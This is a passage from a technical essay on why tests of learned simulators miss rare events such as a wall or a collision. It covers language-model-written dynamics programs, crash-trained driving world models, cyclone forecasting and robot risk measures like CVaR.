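
Whether the test detects a wrong drag depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, even the simulator with doubled drag would pass about 85% of tests. For the missing wall, changing the tolerance within this range made no difference.

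A tighter tolerance would not catch the mode-blind simulator in more rollouts, because the simulator makes no small errors. The real cart stops at the wall, so the simulator's error there is at least as large as the speed it predicts. In each of the 25 rollouts that reached the wall, the largest error was at least about 0.40. A tolerance of one millionth therefore flags the same 25 of the 2,000 rollouts as a tolerance of 0.3.

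A tighter tolerance could in principle detect very gentle contacts that a looser one misses, but there are very few of these because the cart has to be almost stationary and extremely close to the wall. Both conditions become harder to meet as the contact becomes fainter. Aguilar Martín proved that the probability of a rollout whose errors are all smaller than ε falls at least as fast as ε².

On a real machine, the tolerance cannot be tighter than the sensor noise, and a loose tolerance may hide impacts. To test this, Aguilar Martín added bounded random noise to the readings for the cart with the wall at 4, and accepted a simulator if the noise could explain every difference. Of 200 tests with 20 rollouts each, 189 contained a contact. With noise of up to ±0.3 in each reading, the mode-blind simulator passed only the 11 tests without a contact. It passed 32 tests with noise of up to ±1 and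 106 with noise of up to ±3, so poor sensors can hide an impact that occurred. The experiment assumed that the engineer knew the noise limits exactly and that the cart's motion was free of noise, which is optimistic for real hardware.

### What no score can tell apart

If the sample lacks the event, a cleverer score will not recover it. Let M be the set of all states and actions where the wall rule applies, and suppose that none of the recorded inputs z₁, …, z_n is in M. Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the mode-blind simulator. Any score that looks at a candidate g only through its predictions at the recorded inputs has the form

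S(g) = F(g(z₁), …, g(z_n))

where F may also use the recorded next states in any way at all. The two candidates agree everywhere outside M, so f̂(zᵢ) = f(zᵢ) for every i. The function F receives the same values in both cases, and therefore S(f̂) = S(f).

This proof holds for any choice of M, including average error, largest error, likelihood and the usual single-step losses for training neural networks. A simulator in which the cart bounces off the wall or jumps back to the start gets the same score as the true dynamics.

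The result does not depend on the learning method. Aguilar Martín fitted a linear model by least squares to a sample without wall contacts. The model reproduced the cart's motion to about 14 decimal places and passed the test at a tolerance of one billionth, but it predicted that the cart would go straight through the wall. The same failure occurred with language models when neither the description nor the sample contained the wall. In all 20 such samples, the program omitted the wall but passed its test, and the planner got stuck against the real wall.

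The proof does not cover scores that run a candidate forward for several steps from its own predictions, because they query inputs that nobody recorded. On the cart, running several steps does not help if the score replays the recorded actions, because the mode-blind simulator predicts each step correctly and so starts the next one from a correct state. New actions could take the simulated cart past 8, where the two candidates differ, but no recording shows which one is right.

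The information has to come from another source. An engineer may know that the track has an end, or find the wall on a drawing, and include it in the description. When Aguilar Martín's description stated the wall rule, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote a correct program on the first attempt in all 40 runs. An engineer can also use this knowledge to choose tests, such as a constant push to the right.

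Prior knowledge can also be wrong, and a sampled test cannot detect a false rule if the sample doesn't include the states where the rule applies. The pendulum has a stop on one side only, at an angle of 1.4. From one sample, the language model Claude wrote a program with a second stop at −1.4, apparently because it expected symmetry. The pendulum never swung that far in the recorded rollouts, so the program passed with a perfect score. Another sample did include swings past −1.4, and the test on that sample rejected the same rule. Any rule that an engineer or a language model adds from general knowledge needs its own test in the states where it applies.

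### When rollouts are not independent

The formula (1 − r)^N assumes independent rollouts. Without that assumption, the chain rule of probability still gives an exact result:

P(miss) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_N)

Here rᵢ is the probability that rollout i contains the event, given that no earlier rollout did. If every rᵢ lies between ℓ and u, the miss probability is between (1 − u)^N and (1 − ℓ)^N. However, the event's overall frequency no longer determines these conditional probabilities.

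Suppose the cart's battery is weak on half of all days, and a cart with a weak battery never reaches the wall under random actions. On the other days, 2.28% of rollouts reach it. The overall rate is still 1.14%, so the formula for independent rollouts gives 262 rollouts for a 5% chance of missing the wall. But if the engineer records all 262 in one day, that chance is just over 50%. Each rollout that doesn't reach the wall makes it more likely that this is a weak-battery day, and so makes the next rollout less likely to reach it. Spreading the rollouts over many days, rather than recording more on the same day, would fix this.

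The calculations above count rollouts because the transitions within a rollout are strongly dependent. A test with 3,200 transitions from 40 rollouts has only 40 independent chances to reach the wall, so setting N = 3,200 in the formula would greatly overstate the test's power.

### Two missing modes

A simulator can omit more than one mode. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rarities of two events and r_∪ the probability that a rollout contains at least one of them. The probability that N independent rollouts contain neither is (1 − r_∪)^N. The two separate rarities do not determine r_∪, but they limit it:

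max(r₁, r₂) ≤ r_∪ ≤ min(1, r₁ + r₂)

The lower limit applies when the rarer event happens only in rollouts that also contain the more common one. The upper limit applies when the two never happen in the same rollout, which is possible only if their rarities add up to no more than 1. Multiplying (1 − r₁)^N by (1 − r₂)^N is correct only if the events are independent within a rollout.

Aguilar Martín tested the independence assumption on a third system, a point that moves in a plane with two sticky patches, using 50,000 rollouts for each layout. In one layout, rollouts touched both patches less than half as often as independence would predict, because a point that sticks to the near patch has less time to reach the far one. In another, they touched both about twice as often as predicted, because the route to the far patch usually passes the near one. No fixed correction to the product of the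 two probabilities would work for both layouts.

Fixing a common fault removes the error that was causing the simulator to fail its test, and a remaining rare fault is then as hard to find as if it had been the only one from the start. In a typical layout, 14.2% of rollouts touched the near patch and about 0.8% touched the far one. A simulator that omits both patches passes a 40-rollout test only about 0.15% of the time. If the engineer then adds the near patch and tests again, the simulator passes about 72% of the time with the far patch still missing. The 72% is rough because the 0.8% comes from only a handful of contacts in 600 rollouts.

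### A fresh acceptance sample

When the same rollouts serve for training and for acceptance, a program written without the wall passes automatically. Drawing a separate sample for acceptance gives the wall a second chance to appear. With N_tr training rollouts and N_g acceptance rollouts, Aguilar Martín proved that the probability of missing the event in training and then releasing the resulting mode-blind program is

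(1 − r)^N_tr × (1 − r)^N_g = (1 − r)^(N_tr + N_g)

The exponents add under two assumptions:

1. If the training sample lacks the event, the procedure produces a mode-blind program.
2. A mode-blind program fails the acceptance test exactly when the acceptance sample contains the event.

The first assumption is about the learner, and it would fail if a language model guessed from general knowledge that there was a wall. The second holds almost automatically for a program that is exact everywhere else. A mode-blind program can also be released when the event was in the training sample but the learner failed to pick up the rule. The formula leaves those cases out, so it gives a lower limit on the probability of releasing a mode-blind program.

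With the wall at 8 and 40 rollouts in each sample, the formula gives a probability of 0.40 that both samples miss the wall, compared with 0.63 for a single sample. Over 40 separate pairs of samples, Aguilar Martín observed 10 double misses, a rate of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0.142 to 0.402. The training samples alone missed the wall 20 times, while the formula predicts about 25. Both predictions fall inside their intervals, but the double-miss prediction is barely inside. Forty pairs are too few to confirm the formula precisely, and checking its assumptions directly gives stronger support.

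Aguilar Martín scored 1,034 programs from the experiments on all three systems on 40 fresh rollouts each, without letting the language model revise them. Sixty of the programs came from an incomplete description and a training sample without the event, and all 60 were mode-blind, as the first assumption requires. The test rejected all 35 of these whose fresh rollouts contained the event and accepted all 25 whose fresh rollouts lacked it, as the second assumption requires.

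In the same experiment, 40 of the 650 programs (6%) that scored perfectly on their own samples failed on fresh rollouts. All 40 came from descriptions that omitted a mode, and 39 of them made errors only where that mode applied. The 6% understates the share of bad programs in the collection, because the 25 mode-blind programs described above passed both tests.

The fresh test passed 613 programs, including three that had narrowly failed on their own samples. Aguilar Martín ran all 613 on 100 further rollouts and found no errors outside the modes, but the tests still missed some errors. Four pendulum programs written by the GPT models had the real stop right but included an invented one on the other side. Three of the four passed both the fresh test and the 100 extra rollouts because no rollout reached the invented stop. A comparison with the true equations on a dense grid of states and actions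 found between 131 and 280 errors in each of the four, but an engineer testing against a real pendulum does not have those equations.

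## Learning a rare transition from few examples

A learner cannot discover the wall from the training data unless at least one rollout touches it. If only a few do, the result depends on whether the learner can infer a general rule from those few unusual transitions.

### Rules with a single threshold

Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its smaller version the equations of motion for the cart or the pendulum, without the wall or the stop, and a sample with at least one contact. After the usual rounds of revision, the models' programs contained exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts. The rule for the wall at 8 takes one line of code, and the larger model never needed more than one revision for it.

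Many of the 111 attempts used the same recordings, so they are not independent. Every attempt succeeded on 50 of the 56 distinct samples (89%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 96%).

The data make this rule unusually easy to find. After every contact the cart is at exactly position 8 with velocity 0, so the recording contains the missing number. The language model only has to extrapolate this outcome to every speed.

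Two of the six failures were cart programs that did not make that guess. One stopped the cart only if its predicted position was within 0.15 of a wall at position 4 and its speed was at most 2.5, so a cart arriving at speed 4 would pass through it. The acceptance test rejected both programs. The other four failures were the pendulum programs with an invented second stop.

Qwen did worse. It recovered neither the wall nor the stop from any sample with a contact, and one of its rules applied only when the cart's velocity was zero or negative, so it did not cover a cart driving into the wall. Three samples per system are weak evidence about Qwen, but they show that the 105 successes depend on the language model.

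### Rules about a region

The third test system is the point that moves in a plane with sticky patches. A patch has centre (a, b) and radius R. If the point's next position (x′, y′) would satisfy

(x′ − a)² + (y′ − b)² ≤ R²

then the point stays where it is and its velocity becomes zero. In 156 attempts from samples with at least one contact, no program recovered the patch. The attempts covered circular patches, square patches and a more detailed prompt. The same language models wrote the patches perfectly when the description stated them, so they were able to express the rule.

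With the standard prompt, half of the programs for circular patches (38 of 76) made everything on one side of a straight line sticky. A prompt that asked for a region eliminated these dividing lines, but the new programs used ellipses, rectangles or clusters of tiny circles around the observed contacts. For square patches, some programs used circles.

Aguilar Martín then changed the experiment in several ways, each aimed at one possible explanation:

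| Change | Explanation tested | Patch recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for a region, with three times the budget | Poor prompt or too few revisions | 0 of 40 |
| Square patch | Curved edges are hard | 0 of 40 |
| Claude instead of GPT | Weakness of one model family | 0 of 3 |
| Prompt names the variable that triggers the rule | Wrong variable | 0 of 40 |
| Point stops inside the patch | No data from the interior | 0 of 40 |
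| Point moves to the patch's edge on contact | No data from the interior | 0 of 40 |
| Contacts spread around more of the edge | One-sided data | 0 of 40 |

Most of these changes also altered something else. For example, letting the point stop inside the patch produced eleven times as much contact data. Even so, too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the results stay at zero with much more of it.

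In an eighth variant, a sticky band ran across the whole plane and no rollout got past its near edge, so a program that makes everything beyond that edge sticky is correct on every transition that can occur. Nineteen of the larger model's 20 programs passed both their own test and a fresh one without describing the band. Their errors are harmless because a planner's simulated point also stops at the near edge, before it reaches the states where the program is wrong. No data could have identified the band, so this variant can't be used to judge the language model's ability.

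The failures on circular patches led to few dangerous releases. Only eight programs matched their own samples perfectly, and all eight failed on a fresh acceptance sample. A learner that sees an event but gets the rule wrong is much less dangerous than one that never sees it, provided the test is strict and the test sample also includes the event.

### Where the language model fails

Two further experiments gave the language model part of the answer. When the description said that the patches were circles and gave their centres but not the radius, the larger model inferred the radius exactly in all 20 runs, and each program matched the true rule at all 9,020 points of a test grid. When the description said only that the patches were circles, the model failed in all 20 runs, and 16 of those programs contained a region no bigger than a single grid point.

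The samples often held enough information to locate the patch. For each contact, the known equations give the landing point, which is where the point would have gone if there were no patch. The point started that step outside the patch, so the landing point is inside the patch and within one step of its edge. A circle through points (x, y) satisfies

x² + y² = 2ax + 2by + c, where c = R² − a² − b²

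This equation is linear in a, b and c, so ordinary least squares can find all three, and the radius follows from c. Aguilar Martín fitted a circle this way with three lines of code. On 12 of 20 samples, the errors in the centre and the radius were both within a tenth of the radius.

The contacts in those samples typically covered only 111° of the circle. When the rollouts started from a ring around the patch, the contacts covered 185°, and the fit succeeded on all 20 samples. The language model still recovered none, even when told to look for a circle.

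These results narrow the failure to locating the region. The language model can write the rule and work out a missing radius, but it did not work out the centre and radius together from data sufficient for a simple regression.

The regression had one advantage in that someone had already decided to fit a circle. The data alone can't prove that the patch is round, since a polygon drawn tightly around the observed landing points is also consistent with every sample. But in all 20 samples, the data do rule out a straight edge, which was the most common wrong answer.

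The language model's failure remains unexplained. The model may be poor at regression on numbers presented as text. The revision loop also kept no memory of earlier attempts, and the prompt never asked the model to fit parameters. Aguilar Martín did not try giving it a fitting tool. A coding agent that could run those three lines itself might well solve the problem, so the score of 0 of 156 is better evidence about this procedure in July 2026 than about language models in general.

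### A linear model and an explicit threshold

The earlier linear model learned the cart's motion almost perfectly from a sample without wall contacts. Aguilar Martín also fitted the same kind of model to the sample of 3,200 transitions that included four contacts. Its largest error away from the wall was about a trillion times higher, at 0.012, and it still predicted that the cart would go through the wall.

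The damage comes from least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, so an error of 1 at a single contact counts as much as a million errors of 0.001. The fit therefore reduces the errors at the contacts slightly by adding small errors everywhere else. A linear model cannot bend at the wall, and a smooth one could do so only by changing very steeply there. Adding the contacts also raised the small neural network's average error away from the wall from 0.0035 to 0.0060, and the network did not learn the wall either.

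For comparison, Aguilar Martín built a model that kept the true equations and learned only where the cart stops. From the same four contacts, it recovered a threshold of exactly 8.0. It then predicted all 3,200 held-out transitions exactly, and the planner performed as well with it as with the true dynamics. Three contacts were enough, but with none, the model failed to predict the stop at the wall, just as the others had.

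The comparison was unequal because the threshold model started with the equations and the form of the missing rule. It shows that a model must be able to represent a hard boundary to learn one from a few examples, and that the model does not have to be a program written by a language model. Such a program can represent any rule without an engineer choosing its form in advance, but this flexibility was only enough to learn the wall, not the patches.

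A model with the right form still needs enough data. A model that fits two circles found the near patch on 12 of 20 samples but never found both patches, because the samples contained too few contacts with the far one.

### Crashes missing from driving data

Rather than fitting a threshold, video world models for cars learn what a collision looks like from recorded collisions, and most driving datasets have almost none. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a 2026 preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that this is only partly because dangerous situations are rare. Human drivers also usually brake or swerve in time, so even the dangerous situations in the data end safely.

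The cart equivalent would be recordings of a driver who always brakes before the wall, which would show many approaches and no contacts. Under random actions, collecting more rollouts eventually produces a contact, but r is zero for this driver, so more recordings would still contain none.

The researchers trained a video model on a mixture of routine and accident footage. The nuScenes dataset supplied 7,700 clips of ordinary city driving. MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos, supplied 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful ones. Crashes made up about 40% of the clips before the researchers repeated some to balance turns against straight driving. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users, because these are small and the background would otherwise dominate the error.

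The model receives one camera frame and a planned path for the car, and generates 25 frames of video. The main test used 100 accident scenes that were not in the training data. With half a second left before the impact, the model generated a collision in 86% of the scenes. Two earlier driving models, Vista and GEM, did so in 9% and 12%.

In the earlier models' videos, the car most often avoided the crash by deviating from its given trajectory, for example by slowing down. This is a serious fault in a simulator used for planning, because the planner evaluates one action using a prediction for another. In other videos, the gap between the two vehicles never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

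Training on so many crashes might make the model predict them everywhere. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, it generated a collision in four (8%), compared with one (2%) for each of the earlier models. With so few clips, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model generated a collision in more than 1%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be too high for a car that brakes at every predicted collision. If one moment in every 10,000 is half a second from a crash, the model would predict about 100 false collisions and at most one real one over 10,000 moments.

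The comparison with Vista and GEM does not isolate the effect of the crash videos, because the new model also had a different training objective and was tested on scenes from the same collection as its crash clips, which probably favoured it. Training the same model with and without the crash clips would test their effect more directly. Still, the similarity between the training and test footage is unlikely to explain the entire gap of more than 70 percentage points.

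The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They took 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. They used a reward function to score the video generated for each path, then chose the path with the higher score. This gave a benchmark score of 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the new model's. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

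The last test used recordings from a research van in Wisconsin. In each of six trials, a human drove at low speed while a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossed the van's path. For ten moments in each trial, the model chose between the path the driver took and an alternative. Before the crossing, the alternative was to brake, and during it, to keep going.

| Moments | New model correct | Vista correct |
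|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30) | 90% | 100% |
| During the crossing (30) | 100% | 30% |

The new model made three errors, all at the last moment before the dummy started to cross, when it chose to brake slightly early. Vista's errors during the crossing would have kept the van moving towards the dummy.

The model never controlled the van. It takes about 23 seconds to generate one 25-frame video, which is too slow for live use for now. The 60 moments came from only six trials, so they are far from independent. The test is encouraging for transfer to a new camera and place, but it is not evidence that a van driven by this model would be safe.

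### Plausible scenes and correct transitions

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, addresses missing data differently. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, builds on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo claims that Genie's training on a very large and varied set of videos lets the company simulate situations that its own cars never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac. Further training adds lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars use alongside cameras.

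The claim that broad video training supplies rare scenes is believable, since many videos show elephants and floods. The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder pointed out in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo does not appear to have published validation figures since, although it may have them internally.

A generated scene of a rare event can look right while the transition is wrong. A video model might draw a perfect wall and then wrongly let the cart bounce off it. Similarly, a viewer can judge whether a generated street looks flooded, but judging the transition requires knowing how far the car slides when it brakes at a given speed in that depth of water. Most flood videos don't record the speed, the braking force or the depth.

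In the Wisconsin results, the new model scored level with or somewhat ahead of Vista and GEM on standard measures of video realism for routine driving. An engineer could not have learned from those measures that Vista missed 91 of 100 imminent crashes.

Plausible scenes are still useful for testing. An engineer can check whether the driving software recognises an elephant even if the elephant's next movement isn't exactly right. A failure in such a scene is worth investigating, but a pass is less informative because the simulated car may have stopped on a road with more grip than the real one.

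Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese technology column. Three months earlier, Waymo had presented a simulated flood. The recall shows that a company can generate a hazard in simulation and still have cars that fail to handle it. It doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong, and the column warns against blaming world models for such events, since the fault could lie in perception or in how the car ranks risks.

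### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test of whether a learned simulator can extrapolate, because researchers can remove events from the training data and leave everything else the same. It does not test control, since no planner steers towards the simulator's errors. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained separate versions of FourCastNet, a neural weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Others were trained without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three categories, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested the versions on forecasting Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

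All versions had similar accuracy for global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere in the world could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It did not generalize from weaker storms to the strongest ones, and an engineer who checked only global accuracy would have missed this failure.

Results were more encouraging for the versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin. Sun and colleagues report that the model showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. Examples may therefore not need to come from the place where the simulator will be used, as long as the same physics applies there. Collisions recorded at a test site might likewise help a robot elsewhere, although a result about storms is weak evidence for that.

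### Collecting dangerous examples safely

One way to get an example is to let the accident happen once and react to it. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that marks the position where a prediction failed, then cuts off every simulated path that crosses the mark. On the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough wherever the wall or stop was. With a circular patch in its farthest position, the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. The method needs no new simulator, but the contact it learns from may be a full-speed collision.

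A slow approach gives the same information about the wall at less risk. Under a constant push of 0.1, the cart's speed cannot exceed 1, the limit in the earlier safety requirement. The cart takes about 11 seconds to reach a wall at 8, so the recording must run longer than the standard eight seconds. One such contact shows the wall's position, but faster contacts still need checking because a program can fit the slow ones and fail to stop fast carts, as the earlier one did. This approach works only for hazards that are mild at low speed, since a cart moving slowly towards a drop would still fall.

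The pedestrian dummy also reduces harm, by replacing the person who could be hurt. Accident archives such as MM-AU require no new accidents, but the researchers had to estimate each car's path from the video, and an archive never shows what would have happened if the driver had braked. Physics-based simulation can fill some of these gaps. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the cyclone researchers now propose a feedback loop between AI weather models and physics-based ones. Simulated examples are only as good as the equations behind them, and an engineer who left the wall out of those equations would get no examples of contact with it.

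When the learning has to happen on the real machine, the controller can explore while always keeping a way back. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, give a method that starts from a set of states known to be safe and from limits the system must respect. It repeats four steps:

1. Use the data so far to find every dynamics model that is still plausible.
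2. Look for a plan that respects the limits and ends in the safe set under all of those models.
3. Among such plans, choose one that visits a poorly understood state under at least one of the models.
4. Carry out the plan, record what happens and update the set of plausible models.

If the real system does not reach the plan's target state, the difference between the planned and actual paths provides new information about the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps the system within its limits throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, as far as the measurement noise allows.

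Suppose the cart must never go past position 7, but its drag is uncertain. The cart coasts further at low drag, so at first the controller must approach 7 slowly enough to stop and return even at the lowest plausible drag. Each run narrows the range of plausible drags and allows a faster approach.

The model would learn the cart's drag this way, but the cart would never touch the wall at 8. That is fine for a controller that has to stay below 7 anyway, since it doesn't need to predict what a collision does. But someone has to set the limit. If nobody knew about the wall and the limit were 12, the guarantee would not hold. The proof assumes that similar states and actions lead to similar next states, and at a hard wall they don't. So a slow push to find the wall should come first.

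## Risk measures beyond the average

Danger is an average, so a small loss on every run can have the same danger as a rare loss of everything. With the wall at position 4, the cost of what the procedure releases is 1.03 with probability 0.003 and zero otherwise, which gives the earlier danger of 0.003. A procedure that always released a simulator with a play cost of 0.003 would have the same danger, but hardly anyone would notice the loss. A risk measure turns a distribution of costs into a single number, and the mean is only one such measure.

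### What each measure ignores

The failure probability is the chance that the cost exceeds a chosen limit. Here it is 0.003 for any limit from 0 up to 1.03, and it would still be 0.003 if each failure cost a thousand times as much.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines the 95% value at risk (VaR) as the smallest amount that the loss has a 95% probability of not exceeding, and gives 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels. At all three, the cart's VaR is zero because 99.7% of outcomes have zero loss. At levels above 99.7%, it is 1.03. Like the failure probability, VaR does not reflect how large the losses beyond its threshold are.

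The worst-case cost has the opposite weakness because it ignores probability. With the wall at 2, the test passes the mode-blind simulator about once in four million runs, but the worst-case cost is still 1.03.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. For the wall at 4, the worst 1% consists of all the failures (0.3%) and some harmless outcomes (0.7%), so the CVaR is

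(0.003 × 1.03 + 0.007 × 0) / 0.01 ≈ 0.31

The worst 0.1% of outcomes are all failures, and the CVaR over them is 1.03. CVaR depends on both the probability and the size of the losses, but not on anything outside the tail or on how the cost varies within it.

| Measure | Wall at 4 | Wall at 8 | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (danger) | 0.003 | 0.65 | Whether the loss is steady or rare |
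| Failure probability | 0.003 | 0.63 | Size of the loss |
| VaR, 99% | 0 | 1.03 | Losses beyond the threshold |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.31 | 1.03 | Variation within the tail |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.03 | Variation within the tail |
| Worst case | 1.03 | 1.03 | Probability |

The common textbook definition of CVaR, the expected loss when the loss exceeds VaR, works for smoothly distributed losses but not for the cart, whose cost has only two values. At the 99% level, the cart's VaR is zero. The average of the outcomes above zero is 1.03, and the average of those at or above zero is 0.003, but neither is the average over the worst 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, solve this by counting only part of the probability at the VaR towards the tail. On the cart, 70% of the tail then has cost 0 and 30% has cost 1.03, which gives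 a CVaR of 0.31 again.

They also give a formula that finds CVaR without working out the VaR first. For a tail fraction q,

CVaR = the minimum over t of: t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / q

For t between 0 and 1.03, the expression equals 0.309 + 0.7t when q = 0.01 and is smallest at t = 0. When q = 0.001, it equals 3.09 − 2t and is smallest at t = 1.03. In both cases, the minimum is the CVaR and the minimizing t is the VaR. To estimate CVaR from data, an engineer replaces the expectation with a sample average.

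### Choosing and measuring the tail

The cart's CVaR is 0.06 over the worst 5% of outcomes, 0.31 over the worst 1% and 1.03 over the worst 0.3%. An engineer who accepts a CVaR of up to 0.1 would therefore approve the procedure using the 5% tail and reject it using either of the other two. The right tail depends on how bad a failure is, who suffers it and how many times the procedure will run, so measuring the cart cannot settle the choice. Over 1,000 independent runs, for example, the chance of at least one bad release is about 95%. People who set the tail after seeing the results can get almost any verdict they want, so they should set it beforehand.

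Computing the CVaR over a smaller tail isn't always better. Over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the CVaR is the same with the wall at 4 as with the wall at 8, although the procedure releases the mode-blind simulator about 200 times as often with the wall at 8. Reporting the mean alongside the CVaR shows this difference.

Estimating CVaR also requires samples from the tail, and CVaR does not make these rare failures easier to find. Suppose an engineer repeats the procedure 100 times with the wall at 4 and records the cost each time. There is a 74% chance that every recorded cost is zero, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero for every tail fraction. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 1,000 repetitions, or 40,000 test rollouts. Importance sampling can reduce this number.

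### Axioms for robot risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, asked which properties any sensible risk measure for robots should have. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The risk is the size of the deposit, and it should satisfy six axioms:

1. Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
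2. Translation invariance: adding a certain cost c raises the deposit by c.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same factor multiplies the deposit by that factor.
4. Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
5. Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs rise and fall together, their joint deposit equals that sum.
6. Law invariance: costs with the same distribution need the same deposit.

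The only measures that satisfy all six are the mean, CVaR, the worst case, and any weighted average of CVaRs over different tail fractions.

Many robotics papers instead use the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone test this on two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. One has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has 2, 2, 3 and 4. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising it would choose the second, which is never better and sometimes worse. This breaks monotonicity. (Their table also lists the measure as failing translation invariance, but adding a constant doesn't change the variance, so it satisfies that axiom.)

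The same thing can happen with the cart's acceptance test. With the wall at 10, the mode-blind simulator passes the test 91% of the time, and the cost is then 0.98. The mean plus twice the variance is about 1.05 with the test and 0.98 without it. An engineer minimising this measure would skip the test, even though the test can only lower the cost.

VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose two carts each have the wall at 4, and the tail is 0.5%. Each cart fails with probability 0.3%, which is less than 0.5%, so its VaR is zero. If each has its own independently tested simulator, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.6%, which exceeds the tail, so the VaR of their total cost is 1.03.

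CVaR gives more sensible results for the two carts. Each cart alone has a CVaR of about 0.62 over the worst 0.5%. Their combined CVaR is 1.03 if their simulators passed separate tests, but 1.24 if they share one simulator, because they then fail together. The mean total cost is about 0.006 in both cases, so the mean alone gives no reason to avoid using one simulator for a whole fleet.

The axioms are less convincing for some uses. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which suits repairs better than injuries. Positive homogeneity is doubtful if a loss twice as large would bankrupt the owner. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question the two axioms about combining costs when the costs belong to one movement. A humanoid robot can't separate keeping its torso upright from keeping its gaze on a target, so it makes little sense to ask for a deposit on each. For a yes-or-no requirement,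 such as never hitting the wall at a speed above 1, the failure probability is enough.

A controller that replans can also make risk assessments that contradict each other over time. Suppose it accepts a plan if the CVaR over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is at most zero, where negative costs are savings. The plan leads with equal probability to state A, where the costs 2, −2 and −2 are equally likely, or to state B, where the costs 1, −1 and −1 are equally likely. The CVaR is zero in each state, so the controller will accept the plan whichever state it reaches. But at the start, the worst four of the six equally likely outcomes average 0.25, so it rejects the plan. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end. This removes the contradiction, but they admit the resulting number is harder to interpret.

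### Uncertainty about the simulator

The probabilities in a risk measure can come from two sources. Wang and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the model. A wheel that slips at random creates aleatoric uncertainty. The cart moves without randomness, so any doubt about whether there is a wall is epistemic, and one contact would remove it.

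Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate simulators that all fit the recorded data. Ninety-nine have a clear track and one has a wall at 8. A constant full push right from position 0 returns about 48 on a clear track and 0.02 with the wall, while pushing left returns 17.7 in every candidate. Averaged over the candidates, pushing right returns about 48, far more than pushing left. Pushing right would have the higher average until at least 64 of the 100 candidates contained the wall.

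A planner that maximises the worst candidate's return goes left. If the track is clear, this choice reduces return by about 31 units in every episode, which is more than the planner receives. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the general objection to worst-case planning with a self-driving car that must never crash and so never leaves the garage. CVaR, which averages return over the worst fraction of candidates, is a compromise, but here it makes the planner turn left only when that fraction is smaller than about 1.6%. Over the worst 5% of candidates, pushing right still averages a return of about 39.

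Pooling both kinds of uncertainty hides whether carts would fail separately or all together. If wheels slip independently and cause 1% of episodes to fail, about ten carts in 1,000 fail. If the 1% comes from doubt about the wall, either all the carts fail or none do, as in the earlier fleet with one simulator. It is therefore better to calculate the risk within each candidate first, then report the worst candidates separately.

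These measures don't help if every candidate distribution leaves out the wall. Majumdar and Pavone explain that CVaR, like any measure satisfying the first four axioms, equals the highest expected cost over a set of altered probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 1%, these distributions can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 100. On the cart with the wall at 4, this raises the failure probability from 0.003 to 0.3, and 0.3 × 1.03 is again 0.31. But an outcome with probability zero stays at zero, so if an engineer estimates CVaR by running the controller inside the mode-blind simulator, the result includes no impacts, however small the tail. An engineer can choose a wider set of distributions that includes a possible wall, but only after thinking of that possibility.

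Training several simulators and checking where they disagree doesn't solve this problem either. Aguilar Martín's linear model would fit the cart's motion almost perfectly on any typical sample without wall contacts, so many such models would all predict a clear track. Wang and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans a controller selects, because it selects the plans with the best predicted outcomes.

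### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues sort evidence about the safety of learned simulators into four levels:

| Level | What it measures | Cart with the wall at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy of predictions and uncertainty | Mode-blind simulator passes the test about 63% of the time |
| Planning | Quality of the choices made with the simulator | Play cost of 1.03 |
| Behaviour | What happens when the controller acts | Wall contact in all 20 episodes |
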